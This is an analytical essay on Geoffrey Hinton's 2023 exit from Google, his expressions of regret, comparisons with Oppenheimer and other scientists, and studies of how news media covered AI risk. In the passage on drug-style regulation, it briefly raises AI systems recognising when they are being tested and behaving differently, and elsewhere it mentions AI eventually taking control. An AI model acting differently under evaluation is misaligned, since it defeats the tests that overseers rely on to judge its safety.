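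But that interview also shows why he might have wanted to leave. In *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an online forum thread, one viewer wrote that Hinton had seemed largely dismissive of apocalyptic scenarios and had cited Google as a company that took great care. A month later the same viewer read the *Times* and was astonished. Hinton's beliefs may have hardened in between, but by his own account they had changed during 2022, so part of the difference was probably that he had held back in the interview. "You don't feel right saying things that will damage the big company," he said in 2025, even if you could get away with it.

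### The resignation as a costly signal

A costly signal is an act that is evidence of sincerity because an insincere person would be unlikely to accept the loss it involves. When a tenant tells her neighbours that their building is about to collapse, they have more reason to believe she means it if she has already moved out and forfeited her deposit.

When he left Google, Hinton gave up his salary, his title and his early view of the company's systems. That early view had mattered to him, since he had seen chatbots there about a year before the public saw ChatGPT. He also turned down the chance to work on safety with the resources of one of the world's richest companies.

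Hinton kept much more than he gave up by leaving Google. He had joined the company to make his family financially secure, and he said in 2025 that his children "have enough money". The job was part-time, and he was past the age when most people retire. He kept his Turing Award and his affiliation with the University of Toronto, and The Logic, a Canadian business publication, noted that he was also chief scientific adviser to the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto.

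Leaving also brought Hinton attention. Three days after the announcement, Fortune (2023) reported that he said he was getting a request to talk every two minutes. Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker, who had lost or left jobs at Google after open conflict with the company, had faced worse consequences for their criticism and said so.

The strength of a signal can be put as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that Hinton sincerely feared losing control of AI, and the rule for updating on the evidence is:

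odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hinton had a 30 per cent chance of leaving that spring if he was sincerely worried and a 10 per cent chance if he was not, since people of 75 do retire. Someone who began at even odds that he was sincere should then move to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, when he left. A researcher of 35 with a full-time job and decades of salary ahead might have only a 10 per cent chance of leaving and warning the public if she were worried, and a 0.5 per cent chance if she were not, so her departure would move the odds to 20 to 1. Hinton's resignation is therefore real evidence that he was worried, but weaker evidence than hers would be.

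Other evidence besides his resignation suggests that Hinton was sincere. He warned against the technology on which his reputation is built, which few people do for effect. He praised Google just after leaving it, when attacking it would have made a better story. He also told a podcast audience that he had really left because he was old and kept making mistakes in his code, which someone who wanted to pass for a martyr would not do.

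Leaving also gave Hinton independence, which is separate from sincerity. While Google employed him, outsiders could learn very little from his silence about its products, because he might have been silent out of loyalty. His praise was suspect for the same reason, as he recognized. After May 2023, nobody could attribute his silence or praise to his salary.

Hinton left Google because of what he believed about AI, and someone with those beliefs would have left whether or not the beliefs were correct. Once a reader accepts that he was sincere, his resignation adds essentially no evidence for the forecast that AI will escape human control. Any support he gives the forecast has to come from his arguments and expertise.

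### What the three laureates stood to gain

If Hinton's Google salary was a reason to discount what he said, the same question arises about Bengio and LeCun, and about Hinton since he left.

| | May 2023 | Late 2026 | How his position might bias him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Had just left Google; university and Vector Institute posts | Emeritus professor; a foundation supports his advocacy | Towards alarm, since his funding and public role depend on the danger; against it, if he still has money in AI companies |
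| Bengio | Professor at the University of Montreal | Professor; also leads the non-profit LawZero | Towards alarm, since LawZero exists to make AI safe |
| LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta | Chairman of AMI Labs, his own company | Against alarm, since limits on AI development could hurt his business |

Goldberg (2026) reported in January that a gift from Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, supports Hinton's work as a "global ambassador for AI safety" and lets him choose the events that matter most. The foundation also funds efforts to prepare society for advanced AI, so it presumably has an interest in his continuing to warn about it. Hinton has also had a financial interest in the AI industry as an investor in Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Yet at Toronto Tech Week in 2025, on stage with Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst, who had once worked for him at Google, he compared big AI companies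 to big oil companies in their resistance to regulation, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says AI companies resistant to “regulations with teeth”*.

Income cannot explain why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds about AI. Hinton changed his while Google was paying him. His advocacy gift became public more than two years after his first warnings, and Bengio founded LawZero two years after his own. The money may, however, make it awkward for either man to change his mind again.

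LeCun's case is harder to interpret, because he has kept the same opinion after changing jobs, and both jobs gave him the same interest in holding it. But people can clearly hold that opinion without a salary from an AI company, since Bengio also called the fear of superintelligent machines science fiction in 2018, when he was a university professor.

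## Regret and the comparison with Oppenheimer

Hinton's departure from Google became a story about remorse on its first day, because Metz reported that a part of Hinton regretted his life's work. Metz ended the article with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, but he no longer did. His answer had been, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it."

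### What Hinton has said, 2015 to 2026

Hinton was already echoing the line in 2015. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had written a book on the dangers of superintelligence, describes a conversation between the two men at the Royal Society in London. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and he thought political systems would use it "to terrorize people". Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. "I could give you the usual arguments," Hinton replied. "But the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

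The reporter then asked Hinton whether people could control such an AI. He said there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence", with the partial exception of babies and their mothers. He still makes this argument, but he has changed his estimate of when the danger might arrive. As late as 2021, according to the Daily Times, a Pakistani newspaper, he told graduates of an Indian university that autonomous weapons frightened him much more than robots taking over, which he thought "a very long way off".

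By May 2023 Hinton no longer thought so. Metz paraphrased Hinton's regret but quoted him directly on how he consoled himself, with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

Hinton was more exact about his regret in October 2024, when he spoke by telephone to the Nobel press conference. *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (Johnston, 2024) gives his answer in full. He distinguished two kinds of regret. One is guilt, which people feel "because you did something you knew you shouldn't have done". The other is about something that "you would do again in the same circumstance" but that may turn out badly. Hinton said he had only the second kind, and he feared that the overall result might be systems cleverer than people that eventually take control.

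He has kept to this distinction ever since. "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again," he said in Stockholm that December (CKPG Today, *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner*, 2024). A year later he told a Chinese publisher that he regretted "a bit" that AI was coming faster than expected (Sun, *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*, 2025). In January 2026 he told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that it made him "very sad" that he had put his life into something that was now extremely dangerous and that people were not taking the danger seriously.

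He went further in November 2026, though with a hedge, when he told the *Guardian* that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it". According to the Greek news site iefimerida, he said in the same interview that he expects humanity to learn within the next decade, perhaps sooner, whether it can manage the risks and enjoy what he calls radical abundance. He added, "My gut is that we're still in control," according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*.

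In the documentary *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, whose title a chatbot suggested, Hinton explains why he keeps speaking out. He feels a duty to do so because his reputation has made him a spokesman, and he thinks he must use all of that reputation for this cause.

His views are more compatible than they may seem. Someone can consistently believe that the world would have been better without AI, that he was not wrong to work on it given what he knew, and that it would have arrived without him.

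### What the headlines did to the distinction

On the day Hinton explained that he felt no guilt, The Daily Beast's *‘Godfather of AI’ Who Regretted His Life’s Work Wins Nobel Prize* appeared on the American news site that had announced his "dire warning" in 2023. The article quoted only one remark of his about regret, the "normal excuse" from the year before.

Coverage of the *Newsnight* interview was less accurate. The Indian Express' *‘They will wipe us out’* has a headline explaining why Hinton "now regrets his life's work", but the article reports that he does not regret his role and would make the same decisions again. NDTV's *'Makes Me Very Sad'* quotes his sadness accurately but opens by saying he regrets the technology. The page also has a bullet-point summary, labelled as AI-generated, that begins "Geoffrey Hinton regrets creating AI".

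In November 2026 TechRadar kept the words "it might be that" in its headline. Tom's Guide cut them, so its headline stated the possibility as fact, and added a reference to regret.

These changes matter because the word "regret" on its own suggests that a scientist is confessing to a wrong he knew about at the time. A scientist who says that things may turn out badly is making a forecast, which sounds less certain, and the reader should ask how good it is.

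### Is he right not to feel guilty?

Hinton distinguishes two kinds of regret but leaves out a third, regret for not knowing something one should have known. Lawyers call this kind of failure negligence. A builder who lays foundations without checking the ground has not knowingly done wrong, but if the building collapses, he can't blame bad luck.

Asked during Nobel week what he could have done differently, Hinton said he wished he had worried about the existential threat from AI sooner, according to NobelPrize.org's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. He had always assumed that superintelligence was far off and that worrying about it could wait. He also pointed out that Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, had raised the problem in the early 1950s.

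In December 2025 Hinton told a Chinese interviewer, "I wasn't very aware of the risks, and so I don't feel guilty." That is hard to reconcile with his 2015 conversation with Bostrom, in which he predicted that governments would use AI to terrorise people and doubted that less intelligent beings could control more intelligent ones. He said then that he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

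A fair defence is that he had finished most of the work for which he is famous by 2015, and he thought the danger would not arrive until after 2070, which left decades for other people to deal with it. This defence works fairly well for loss of control but much less well for misuse, since he believed that agencies such as the American National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology.

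Hinton judges others more strictly than himself. He told the *Guardian* that he does not trust Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at all, and that Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk "understand the risks" but would "rather have the money". If that is true, they are doing something they know to be wrong, which is how he defines guilty regret. Altman had insisted in September that the world should trust his company to do the right thing, according to Știrile ProTV. Hinton is presumably right that continuing for money in 2026, with the danger close, is worse than continuing out of curiosity in 2015, when he thought it was half a century away, but he also saw a risk and went ahead.

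On the excuse that someone else would have done it, Hinton told Sun's interviewer that without Newton or Einstein physics would have waited a long time, but that without him AI "might have been delayed a week or two". This is hard to believe. In the Nobel interview he recalls that almost everybody in computer science thought neural networks were nonsense, and says that people who work in such a field have to be confident they are right when everyone else disagrees. People like that are difficult to replace. But backpropagation had several inventors, LeCun and Bengio also persisted, and faster chips and larger datasets would have arrived regardless. A delay of some years seems more plausible than either two weeks or a generation.

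Even if someone else would have done exactly the same work, that would not settle the moral question. A getaway driver can't clear himself by pointing out that the gang knew another driver. Hinton seems to see this, since he called the argument an excuse himself.

### Bengio's "lost" and his essay on changing his mind

At the end of May 2023 the BBC published an interview with Bengio under a headline saying that he felt "lost" over his life's work. "You could say I feel lost," he said, before adding that one has to keep going, discuss the problem and encourage others to think about it. He also said that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop. His work had given him a direction and an identity, and he was no longer sure of either. He was describing disorientation rather than guilt, and the headline made it sound more like despair.

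In August 2023, Yoshua Bengio published an essay on his website called *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He asked why he and his colleagues had been slow to take the danger seriously. Part of his answer was that researchers want to think well of their work and find it painful to consider that it may do enormous harm. They may therefore understand an argument about the danger without acting on it.

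Bengio's essay is more self-critical than anything Hinton has said on the subject, because Bengio attributes his error partly to wishful thinking, not just to a bad forecast. Wishful thinking helps explain how both men could dismiss the question as late as 2018, but it doesn't show that their current views are correct. LeCun could fairly object that a researcher can avoid an unwelcome conclusion that is false as easily as one that is true, and that a man known for his warnings has a new self-image to protect.

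### What Oppenheimer said, and what he regretted

Oppenheimer made the remark about technical sweetness in 1954, at a hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance, where the hydrogen bomb was one of the issues. In 1949 he had chaired a committee of scientists who advised the American government against a crash programme to build one. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work, and his opposition faded. Asked why, he said that when scientists see something technically sweet they go ahead, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He added that it had been the same with the atomic bomb, and that nobody had opposed making it.

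Oppenheimer was describing how scientists behave and explaining his own change of mind to officials who were questioning his loyalty. He was neither repenting nor giving advice. Hinton's paraphrase in the *Times* omitted the half of the remark most relevant to AI, that scientists argue about what to do with their work only afterwards.

Oppenheimer's feelings about the bomb were mixed. In October 1945 he told President Truman that he had blood on his hands, and two years later he said in a lecture that physicists had "known sin". But in June 1945 he had sat on the panel of scientists that saw no acceptable alternative to military use of the bomb. In 1960 he told reporters in Tokyo that he did not regret his part in the bomb's technical success, though he did feel bad. In 1954 the committee hearing his case had recommended against restoring his security clearance, and he lost it.

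Hinton most resembles Oppenheimer in his attitude to his own work. Both men were troubled by what might come of it, but the popular image of them as penitents leaves out that neither would say he should not have done it.

### The film and the people who used it

Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* opened in July 2023, less than three months after Hinton left Google. It showed a mass audience a scientist horrified by his own success. Nolan told interviewers that leading AI researchers called the present their "Oppenheimer moment".

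People with different aims took up the phrase "Oppenheimer moment", so a listener who hears it applied to AI can't tell whether the speaker wants to stop, regulate or speed up the technology's development. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to armies and intelligence agencies, used it that same month in the title of a *New York Times* essay arguing that the United States should build AI weapons before its adversaries did. Altman complained online that the film would not inspire children to become physicists.

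### Where the analogy breaks down

Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos was secret, and the public learned of the bomb when it destroyed Hiroshima. Hinton and his colleagues published their methods in journals that anyone could read, so people have been able to argue about AI before the worst happens, as they could not with the bomb. But openness also makes the technology harder to contain. Hinton thinks it "crazy" that developers release the weights of large models, because bad actors can then adapt them. He also told Metz that, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody can know whether a company or country is working on AI in secret. This claim is a little too strong, because the largest training runs need data centres that are difficult to hide.

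The American government commissioned, paid for and owned the bomb, and the president decided whether to use it, whereas private companies build most advanced AI and sell it to the public. Hinton told *Newsnight* that the world needs agreements like those on nuclear and chemical weapons, and feared that international cooperation was growing too weak to produce them. For the companies themselves, he now prefers a comparison with drug regulation. He wants an agency like the American Food and Drug Administration that would require developers to give good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before releasing it. His example is thalidomide, a drug of the 1950s that caused severe birth defects. He told the *Guardian* that releasing a product and suing afterwards "isn't the right way to do it".

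The drug comparison suits the industry much better than the bomb does, but it has a weakness, because a pill does not act differently in a trial. If AI systems can tell when they are being tested, as both researchers believe, good trial results will be less reliable evidence of how the systems will behave after release.

The bomb was also a single device with a single purpose, and Oppenheimer directed the people who built it. AI has no single point of completion, and Hinton was one of many people who supplied its methods. He objects to being given the leading role. He told Sun's interviewer that the media love a story in which one person did everything, and that in science this is "nearly always nonsense". He tried to give half of his Nobel money to Terrence Sejnowski, his partner on the Boltzmann machine. Sejnowski declined it, and they used it to found a prize in Sejnowski's name.

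The danger from AI is much less certain than the danger from the bomb was, and much harder to rule out. By 1945 nobody doubted that splitting uranium released energy, and the scientists at the first test disagreed mainly about how large the explosion would be. They had also considered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and calculated that it would not. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for superintelligent AI. Hinton says people are crazy if they are sure that AI will take over or sure that it will be fine.

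The two men also differ in when they began to voice their worries. Oppenheimer's anguish followed two explosions that killed more than 100,000 people, while Hinton speaks about a catastrophe that has not happened and, by his own estimate, probably won't. Hinton's distress may prove needless, but it may also do more good than Oppenheimer's because there is still a catastrophe to prevent.

### Scientists who fit better

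Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on building one, and he left Los Alamos. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reason for leaving. He later spent decades bringing scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss disarmament, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Like Hinton, he left and then campaigned, but he was in his thirties, left before the weapon existed, and had to leave quietly. In October 2026 Bengio urged safety-minded researchers to leave the leading AI companies, which is closer to what Rotblat did than to anything Oppenheimer did.

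Leo Szilard worried much earlier. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". According to The New Yorker, Szilard read the remark the next day, went for a walk in irritation and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He tried to keep the idea secret, later helped persuade Roosevelt to take up the bomb, and in July 1945 organised a petition against using it on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender. By 2015 Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who shares Bostrom's concerns, was telling colleagues the story to show that a breakthrough can come overnight. Szilard's example counts against Hinton's defence that most people don't think about such a problem until it is close. Hinton's view in 2021, that the robots he had in mind were a very long way off, was closer to Rutherford's.

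Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. In January 1947 he published a letter refusing to share his work with a guided-missile researcher. In 1960 he warned in *Science* that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, since they might be unable to intervene in time. Of all these men, he had the fears closest to those of Hinton and Bengio, who took up the same problem, now called the alignment problem, some sixty years later.

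Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is the closest to Hinton in what he built. In 1966 he described ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's statements into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should never hand some decisions to computers, even if computers could make them. But he thought that people overrated the machines, which puts him closer to some of Hinton's critics than to Hinton, who thinks people underrate them.

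None of the four became as famous for his doubts as Oppenheimer, which probably explains why journalists seldom mention them.

### Does remorse come too cheap?

Maria Farrell, an Irish technology writer, published the essay "The Prodigal Techbro" in March 2020, three years before Hinton left Google. She described technology executives who suddenly see that their old employers do harm, and who then receive newspaper columns, book deals and funding as experts on how to rein in those companies. Unlike the biblical prodigal son, who comes home ruined, these executives keep their money and connections, and the public treats their late conversion as a qualification. Farrell wished them well, but objected that activists who had warned about the same companies for years, often damaging their careers, remained short of money and attention.

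Some of this fits Hinton, who lost little by leaving Google and gained an audience that the company's earlier critics never had. But he does not present himself as a repentant sinner, and headline writers supplied much of the repentance that earns him credit.

A better reply applies even to someone who does repent. Societies need insiders to speak up when they change their minds, and fewer will do so if the first response is to ask why they did not speak sooner. Insiders may also know things that outsiders cannot. If Hinton's fame brings him more attention than he deserves, using it to warn about a danger he believes in is better than not using it, and that is roughly the duty he describes in the documentary.

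This justifies listening to him, but Farrell is right that it does not justify listening to him instead of people who had studied the harms for longer. An inventor's regret does not show which of his technology's dangers deserves attention first.

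## Why the warnings became big news

Hinton's warning to the *New York Times* in the spring of 2023 became a much bigger story than the similar one he had given CBS weeks earlier, while he still worked at Google. Even the streetwear site Hypebeast covered the *Times* interview. He was gloomier by then, which probably explains some of the difference. But he had also resigned, which gave newspapers an event to report.

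### How events become news

Journalism researchers use the term news value for any property of an event that makes editors more likely to cover it, such as surprise, conflict or a famous name. Much of their work builds on *The Structure of Foreign News*, by the Norwegian peace researchers Galtung and Ruge (1965). The paper examined how four Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus, and proposed twelve factors that make a foreign event more likely to become news.

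One of the twelve factors is frequency. A murder, which happens between one edition and the next, is more likely to be covered than a social trend that takes years. Another is reference to persons, the tendency of news to present events as the actions of named people rather than the result of social forces. Hinton's resignation fit both factors because it was one man's act on a particular date, whereas the danger he fears has grown over many years through the work of thousands of people.

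Galtung and Ruge also put forward three hypotheses about the whole process. They called them selection, distortion and replication:

- **Selection:** The more of the factors an event satisfies, the more likely it is to become news.
- **Distortion:** Once journalists have chosen a story, they accentuate whatever made it newsworthy.
- **Replication:** Both of these happen again at every step between the event and the reader.

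They added a warning that their article "hypothesises rather than demonstrates" that the factors exist.

Harcup and O'Neill (2001), in *What Is News?*, checked the factors against 1,276 lead stories from three British daily newspapers and proposed a list of ten news values instead. Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, tested this list on 711 lead stories published in ten British newspapers in November 2014. They both read every story, recorded which of the ten values it satisfied, and settled disagreements by discussion. They found bad news in 442 stories (62 per cent), surprise in 345, and good news in only 137. The totals for the ten values add up to 2,263, so the average story satisfied about three.

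They then lengthened the list to fifteen. Exclusivity and conflict were among the additions.

### Scoring the story of 1 May 2023

Seven of the fifteen values are the most relevant to the article in which Metz announced Hinton's departure.

| News value | What it covers | The article of 1 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Stories a news organisation has first, for example from its own interview | Strong: Metz had interviewed Hinton at home before the news was out |
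| Bad news | Death, injury, defeat, loss | Strong, though the harm was only a forecast |
| Surprise | The unexpected or unusual | Strong: an inventor was warning against his own invention |
| Conflict | Arguments, splits, fights | Weak: Hinton had no quarrel with Google |
| Magnitude | Large numbers of people, or a large potential impact | As strong as it can be, since the threat was to everyone |
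| Celebrity | People who are already famous | Weak: Hinton was famous among computer scientists, but probably not among most readers |
| Follow-up | Subjects already in the news | Strong: ChatGPT was five months old and the pause letter less than six weeks old |

Other outlets made up for the story's weak scores on prominence and conflict. Headlines calling Hinton the "godfather of AI" let readers who had never heard of him know that he was important. Reports that he had resigned over ethical fears, or to criticise the industry, added conflict. This roughly fits Galtung and Ruge's distortion hypothesis, that journalists accentuate the features that make a story newsworthy, except that here those features were barely present.

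The story satisfies at least five of the ten values on the older list, because a company as powerful as Google counts as part of the "power elite". That is well above the average of three.

However, a scorer who already knows that a story succeeded can easily give it a high score, and the definitions are loose enough that a determined scorer could find five values in a great many AI stories. Harcup and O'Neill acknowledge that luck, deadlines and convenience also decide what gets into the paper, and that a study of published stories cannot fully separate editors' reasons for choosing a story from the way reporters wrote it. They even see some truth in the answer journalists often give when asked why something is news: "It just is!" In a fair test, people would score several hundred AI stories from the spring of 2023 without knowing how those stories had fared. Researchers would then check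 whether the scores predicted how many other outlets picked up each story.

Bengio is a rougher comparison. He had won the same prize as Hinton and had much the same fears, but he was a university professor with no corporate job to give up. A BBC headline about him at the end of May focused on his feeling "lost" rather than on his argument. This suggests that journalists wanted a personal drama as well as a prediction, but it is only one comparison, and none of these studies measured how much coverage each man received that spring.

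### How one interview becomes many

Metz's newspaper had the exclusive on 1 May, so its competitors could either retell his article or interview Hinton themselves. Within days the BBC, the *Guardian* and The Spectator had interviewed him, and he said much the same thing in several interviews billed as exclusive.

Retelling a published story takes less work than reporting a new one. Harcup and O'Neill review additions to Galtung and Ruge's factors, including prefabrication, which means that a story is much more likely to appear if a journalist can write it quickly from a ready-made text, such as a press release or a cutting. A published interview with a famous scientist is an excellent ready-made text because it already contains the quotations, the background and the alarming forecast, so the second outlet needs only a headline. Each outlet retells the story for its own readers, so each has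 a reason to choose the most striking line and sharpen it, as the BBC did with Hinton's regret.

Hinton's interview with the *Telegraph* in October 2026 spread in the same way. Within days, outlets in several languages had retold it under headlines about the "godfather" of AI. The Slovenian newspaper *Slovenske novice*, for example, reported his claim that AI is already conscious. In 2023 he had made news by resigning from Google, but this time the only news was that he had said something more extreme than before. After his Nobel Prize, he was famous enough for an opinion alone to make news.

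Other outlets picked out different parts of his interview with the *Guardian* the following month. A Romanian news service began its headline with "the godfather of artificial intelligence" and reported his Three Mile Island comparison. The Greek site iefimerida reported his forecast for the next decade, and TechRadar and Tom's Guide built their headlines on his doubts about having developed AI. Someone who saw three of these stories might think that Hinton had given three warnings. Such retelling means that people hear his warnings more often, whatever its effect on their weight as evidence.

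Repetition also makes it harder for researchers to count articles. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 15,539 articles from popular news sites and discarded 4,827 as duplicates or near-duplicates. Some appeared twice only because the researchers had searched several keywords, but others were old articles that a site had republished with small changes, such as a new headline. Their filter would not catch a story retold in different words, so a count of articles partly measures how often outlets copy one another.

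### The experts journalists already knew

Hinton and Bengio were already familiar to the press in 2023. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) summarises a study of how Canadian newspapers covered AI from 2012 to 2021. The full report, *Entraîner l'actualité* (Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues), used interviews with 14 journalists and software that sorted the articles by topic and identified the names in them.

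Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, appeared more often. The most-cited critic of AI was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions. Hinton was named more often than Bengio in the English-language papers but less often in the French-language ones.

These figures come from before the warnings, when newspapers quoted both men as advocates of AI. Hawking's best-known criticism was that AI could end the human race. Bengio, whom the Canadian press turned to most often in those years, told Ford in 2018 that such fears were science fiction, but he adopted Hawking's view five years later.

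One journalist, explaining the choice of sources to the Canadian team, asked who could talk about AI better than "the one who is actually making it". That is a sensible way to choose sources on how a system works, but Dandurand and colleagues object that AI's makers have a stake in its success, and that a press that relies on a few of them will miss things.

The warnings spread quickly partly because journalists had spent a decade presenting Hinton and Bengio as the people who understood AI. In 2023, they did not have to explain to an editor why the two were worth hearing. The earlier coverage also made the warnings surprising. Both men had lent the industry their reputations, so their change of mind was bigger news than another warning from a longtime critic.

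The press in other countries also relies on a small group of people. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier research on thirty years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the media space. The group of reporters is also small. In a sample of 3,098 articles that four American and British outlets published over eleven years, Metz alone wrote more than 200, or about one in fifteen. It is hardly a coincidence that he was the first to report Hinton's departure. The Reuters Institute's overview *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a study in which 33 per cent of the different sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. Hinton worked in both industry and academia until May 2023.

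### How often the press wrote about the danger

Newspapers ran stories about existential risk from AI for years before any of the pioneers warned of it. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a news database on 8 June 2023 for articles mentioning both "existential risk" and AI. She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a marked rise from about 2017. About 200 were in British newspapers, the earliest from 2007.

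The same people appeared regularly in the British articles. Nick Bostrom was there from the start. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, joined him in 2012, when he and two others founded a centre at Cambridge to study existential risks. Some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies. In 2014, Hawking and three other scientists used the Hollywood film *Transcendence* as the occasion for a warning in the *Independent*. Musk appeared more and more often from 2015. Hinton did not appear until 2023, when he left Google.

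These earlier warnings therefore also needed a famous name or an event to become big news. Hinton brought both, and unlike most of the people who regularly warned about AI, he had helped build the technology. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and one of Hawking's co-authors, had been warning about superintelligence for years, but he was not known for work on neural networks and had not left a company to speak out.

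Nerlich surveyed the British articles in a blog post and did not count how often each person appeared. Her search would also have missed articles that described the danger without using the words "existential risk". It may have missed many, since the Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May 2023 uses the word "extinction" instead.

Ryazanov and colleagues have the best measurements of how news coverage of AI changed when ChatGPT arrived. They collected articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the United States, Britain and India. The articles covered 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, with the launch of ChatGPT in the middle, and 5,846 remained after the removal of duplicates and articles that did not mention AI. The average number per month rose from 132 before the launch to 842 after it, a little more than a sixfold rise, although the paper's abstract gives it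 as tenfold.

They then used software to label the situations described in each sentence about AI. A sentence in which artists warn against AI-generated images, for instance, gets the label "Warning", with the artists as the speaker. They compared how common each label was before and after the launch:

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 48,972 | 371,183 |
| "Warning" labels | 37 | 845 |
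| Share | 0.08 per cent | 0.23 per cent |

Warnings' share of the coverage tripled. There was also far more coverage, so the number of warnings rose 23-fold. Someone who read only articles about AI would have noticed the tripling, but an ordinary newspaper reader would have experienced something closer to the 23-fold increase.

Most of these warnings were probably not about extinction. The researchers read 400 randomly chosen sentences that contained a danger-related label, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from concrete abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share that referred to broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to nearly 30 per cent. The share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence stayed at about 1.9 per cent, with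 15 articles before the launch and 100 after it.

This study provides little evidence about Hinton's own effect. It ended a month after he left Google and the day after the extinction statement, and it compared two six-month periods, so it can't separate May 2023 from the months before it. The researchers left out the *New York Times* because it charges readers, and they did not record whom the articles quoted. They think the release of ChatGPT almost certainly caused the main trends, although their method does not formally establish causes. Coverage of AI had been climbing for months by May 2023, and the press already wanted more stories on the subject when Hinton resigned. The follow-up value in his score was therefore mostly due to OpenAI.

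### What most of the coverage was about

Despite the headlines of May 2023, studies of earlier coverage suggest that the press was not generally hostile to AI. In Canada, nearly 45 per cent of the French-language coverage appeared in the business pages, and the most common topics in both languages included finance, the economy and the labour market. In *Freezing out*, a journal article also about Canada, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) write that mainstream coverage often appears to stress the benefits and economic potential of AI over its "growing downsides".

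American newspapers were more critical, but mostly over other issues. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles on AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* in the year to June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46 per cent of them and costs in 37 per cent. In the *Wall Street Journal*, articles that stressed benefits outnumbered those that stressed costs by more than two to one, while in the *Washington Post* half the articles stressed costs.

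The most common complaint by far, made in 53 per cent of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned massive job losses. Within a year the same newspapers were reporting fears that AI would soon become too capable.

Vicsek and colleagues also found that an article's tone correlated with its sources. Articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion stressed benefits 71 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for articles that cited nobody with such a stake. Articles that cited former employees of technology companies leaned towards costs, as did the very few that cited activists. The tone may sometimes have determined the sources, because a reporter who is already writing a critical article will look for a former employee to quote. Either way, a scientist who had just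 left Google was the kind of source that critical articles already used.

The evidence is less clear for the months after ChatGPT's release. Vicsek and colleagues note that some studies found more emphasis on risk, while another found that positive coverage still dominated. Even in Ryazanov and colleagues' later period, when coverage had become more negative, fewer than half of the articles contained any danger-related label, so the warnings were prominent but not typical of articles about AI.

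João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied coverage of AI from June 2020 to September 2023 in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*. In their account, journalists treated the arrival of AI as unavoidable but its outcome as open, and told the story as a drama in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over the ending. They think "hype" is the wrong word for this coverage, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. All three papers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

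This fits the reception of Hinton's warning rather well. He offered a drama with a leading character, an uncertain ending and a ready comparison in Oppenheimer. His excuse that somebody else would have done his work also presents AI as inevitable. Magalhães argues that journalists who present AI this way end up serving the interests of large technology companies, and that they should have given more room to people who call for outright resistance. If he is right, even a frightening story can help the industry, because readers may conclude that nobody can stop AI. The university's announcement does not give the number of articles the two men read, so it is hard to judge how common the pattern was.

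### The count that is missing

None of these studies measures the share of stories about existential risk that rely on the pioneers. The Canadian team counted names, but only up to 2021. Ryazanov and colleagues counted warnings without recording who gave them.

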